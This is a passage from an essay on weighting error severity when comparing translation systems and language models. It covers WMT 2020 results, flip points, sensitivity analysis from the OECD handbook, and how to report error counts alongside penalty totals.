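
The 2020 WMT data can be used to try this on real translation systems. Freitag and colleagues published each system's average penalty points per segment, separately for major and minor errors. Dividing the major points by 5 gives roughly the number of major errors per segment, which can then be multiplied by any other weight.

The human translations dominate every machine system in both language pairs. The margin is smallest in English to German, where one of the three human translations was a deliberate paraphrase of existing ones. The paraphrase had 0.57 points from major errors and 0.85 from minor ones, while the best machine system had 0.94 and 1.14. One human translation from Chinese to English had more points from minor errors than any of the other nine versions. It still dominates the machine systems because it had 0.56 major errors per segment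 and they had at least 0.85.

The choice of raters mattered more than the choice of weights. WMT's original evaluation, by a mix of researchers and translators, ranked the paraphrased German translation last of ten. With the professionals' labels, it never ranks below any machine system, whatever the weights, as long as they increase with severity.

Each language pair has ten versions and so 45 possible comparisons. By this calculation, 42 of the comparisons in German and 40 of those in English have dominance. The other eight flip at these weights:

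| Target language | Better with a lower major weight | Better with a higher major weight | Flip point |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | eTranslation | OPPO | 1.4 |
| German | Online-B | VolcTrans | 1.4 |
| German | eTranslation | Tencent | 10 |
| English | THUNLP | Tencent | 1.1 |
| English | WeChat | VolcTrans | 1.2 |
| English | DeepMind | OPPO | 1.2 |
| English | THUNLP | OPPO | 1.5 |
| English | Tencent | OPPO | 5 |

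Six of the eight flip at a weight of 1.5 or less, so they hardly matter to anyone who thinks a major error is at least twice as bad as a minor one. The last flips at the weight WMT adopted, but the two systems are practically tied, with published totals of 5.19 and 5.20.

The flip points are approximate because the published figures have only two decimals. Tencent's lead over eTranslation on major errors into German is 0.03 points, but it could be anything from 0.02 to 0.04 before rounding, so the true flip point could be anywhere from about 6 to 17. The columns also don't always add up. For Online-B's German translations, the major and minor points add up to 0.06 more than the published total, which is too much for rounding to explain. Calculating the minor points as the total minus the major points moves Online-B's flip point with VolcTrans from 1.4 to 3.6.

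The major column includes the 25-point penalty for a garbled segment, so dividing the column by 5 counts each garbled segment as five major errors. If that penalty stays at 25 while the major weight changes, OPPO does better than eTranslation on translation into German at every major weight from 1 upward, so their ranking no longer flips.

Each minor punctuation error adds only 0.1 points, so the minor column isn't a true count. This affects Tohoku, the best machine system into German, which dominates all the other machine systems in the published columns but made far more punctuation errors than OPPO. If each of those errors added a full point, Tohoku would have about 2.6 points per segment and OPPO about 2.4, so Tohoku would no longer dominate OPPO. A factual error scheme could have the same problem if it counted something as trivial as a wrong middle initial as a full minor error. Before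 relying on dominance, evaluators should decide whether the mildest errors they record are worth counting at all.

Dominance was common in the WMT data because the systems with fewer major errors mostly had fewer errors overall. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013), in *Composite Indices*, show that the share of comparisons that hold under other weights is linked to Kendall's tau, the measure of how similar two rankings are. With two severity levels and no ties, the link is simple:

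share of pairs with dominance = (1 + tau) ÷ 2

In the news study, one assistant dominates the other in only three of the six pairs, so tau between the two thresholds is 0. Knowing which assistant in a pair had more inaccuracies of any kind did not help predict which had more of the significant ones. Four assistants are too few to say whether this is typical, but the result is a reason not to assume that chatbots will behave like the WMT systems.

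### How much other rankings move

Statisticians who combine several measures into one index test the effect of the weights with *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the assumptions behind a result to see how much the result changes. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, demonstrates it on an index of countries' technological achievement. The test varied the weights, the experts who set them, the list of indicators and the method of combining them. The 23 countries moved almost three places in the ranking on average, and those in the middle moved more than those at the top and bottom.

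The method of combining the indicators had the largest effect. South Korea came fifth when the analysts added the scores and sixteenth when they used a geometric mean. The ranking became much steadier once they assumed that everyone agreed on adding. For factual errors, this suggests that whether to use a veto or divide by length may deserve as much attention as whether to deduct 10 or 25 points for a critical error.

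Recent tests on language models differ in whether the order of the top models survives a change of weights. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) ranked models on how well they add logging statements to code. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second under every set of weights tested, and only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4, adjacent in the middle of the ranking, swapped places. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), the same four models stayed at the top under every way of combining the measures, but the order of the first three depended on the weights.

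*BenchScope* (2026) found that first place was much less stable in a ranking that combines six benchmarks. With random weights, the leader changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. The ranking covers well over a thousand models, so many near the top probably have similar scores.

The 38% also depends on how the researchers drew the random weights. The leader changed in 12% of trials when they kept the weights nearly equal, and in 63% when they allowed very unequal weights. A developer could therefore make a ranking look stable by testing only a narrow range of weights. A flip point is harder to manipulate this way, because readers can decide whether the weight is plausible.

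### One score or all the counts?

The OECD handbook describes a long dispute between "aggregators", who want a single overall score, and "non-aggregators", who would keep the indicators separate because they consider any weights arbitrary. The same dispute applies to severity scores.

The best argument for a single score is that people have to choose between models. A hospital that can buy only one has to weigh rare dangerous errors against common harmless ones, and if it writes its weights down, its doctors can object to them. Someone who chooses from a table of separate error counts is still using weights, but nobody else can see them. Separate counts also let each developer quote the severity threshold at which its own model looks best.

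It is tempting to avoid weights by asking which model does better at more of the thresholds, but this can lead in a circle:

| Errors per 1,000 responses | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Major or worse | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Critical | 3 | 1 | 2 |

P beats Q at two of the three thresholds, Q beats R at two, and R beats P at two. The handbook warns of such cycles in methods that compare countries indicator by indicator. These methods also ignore the size of each lead. A penalty total can't produce a cycle. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, P, Q and R get 170, 160 and 150 penalty points, so R does best.

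The best argument against a single score is that it discards information that different users need. A total of 175 points could mean 175 minor errors or 7 critical ones. Someone planning a pub quiz might prefer the model with fewer errors, but a pharmacist would certainly prefer the one with only minor errors. According to the handbook, an index can hide serious failings in one area because good results elsewhere can offset them.

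On balance, publishing the counts is more important than publishing a penalty total, because readers can calculate the total from the counts but can't recover the counts from the total. A score is worth adding when evaluators have a particular use in mind, such as advising patients, and can explain why its weights suit that use. HM Treasury takes a similar view of public spending. It says a single summary figure is not enough to judge value for money, and it requires officials who give extra weight to benefits for poorer households to show the unweighted estimates too.

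### Reporting a comparison

A report on A and B that follows this approach could fit in a small table. The ranges are 95% intervals for a test with 1,000 responses per model, assuming that errors are independent.

| Per 1,000 responses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 100 | 40 |
| Major errors | 10 | 15 |
| Critical errors | 1 (0–6) | 4 (1–10) |
| Major or worse | 11 (5–20) | 19 (11–30) |
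| All errors | 111 (91–134) | 59 (45–76) |
| Penalty total with weights 1, 5 and 25 | 175 (114–236) | 215 (109–321) |

Below the table, the evaluators would state that neither model dominates the other, and that if a major error has a weight of 5, A does better when a critical error counts as more than about 11.7 minor ones. They would also explain how they chose their weights. "Three lawyers estimated how often each kind of error would lose a case" is a good reason, but "we used the MQM defaults and have no evidence about harm" is also useful, because readers then know not to take the total too seriously.

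The flip point needs a range as well, since it depends on the same small counts. B made 3 more critical errors than A. If the gap had been 1, with everything else the same, the flip point would have been 35, and B would have done better under MQM's default weights. If the gap had been 5, the flip point would have been 7. Evaluators can estimate the range by resampling whole answers and recalculating the flip point each time. Some samples may have no flip point because one model dominates the other.

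With 20 models there are 190 pairs, too many to describe one by one. Evaluators could use a grid to mark the pairs in which one model dominates, and list flip points only where they fall within a plausible range, such as a critical weight between 5 and 100. They could also release the labeled errors, so that a hospital that disagreed with some of the labels, and not just the weights, could regrade those errors before comparing the models.
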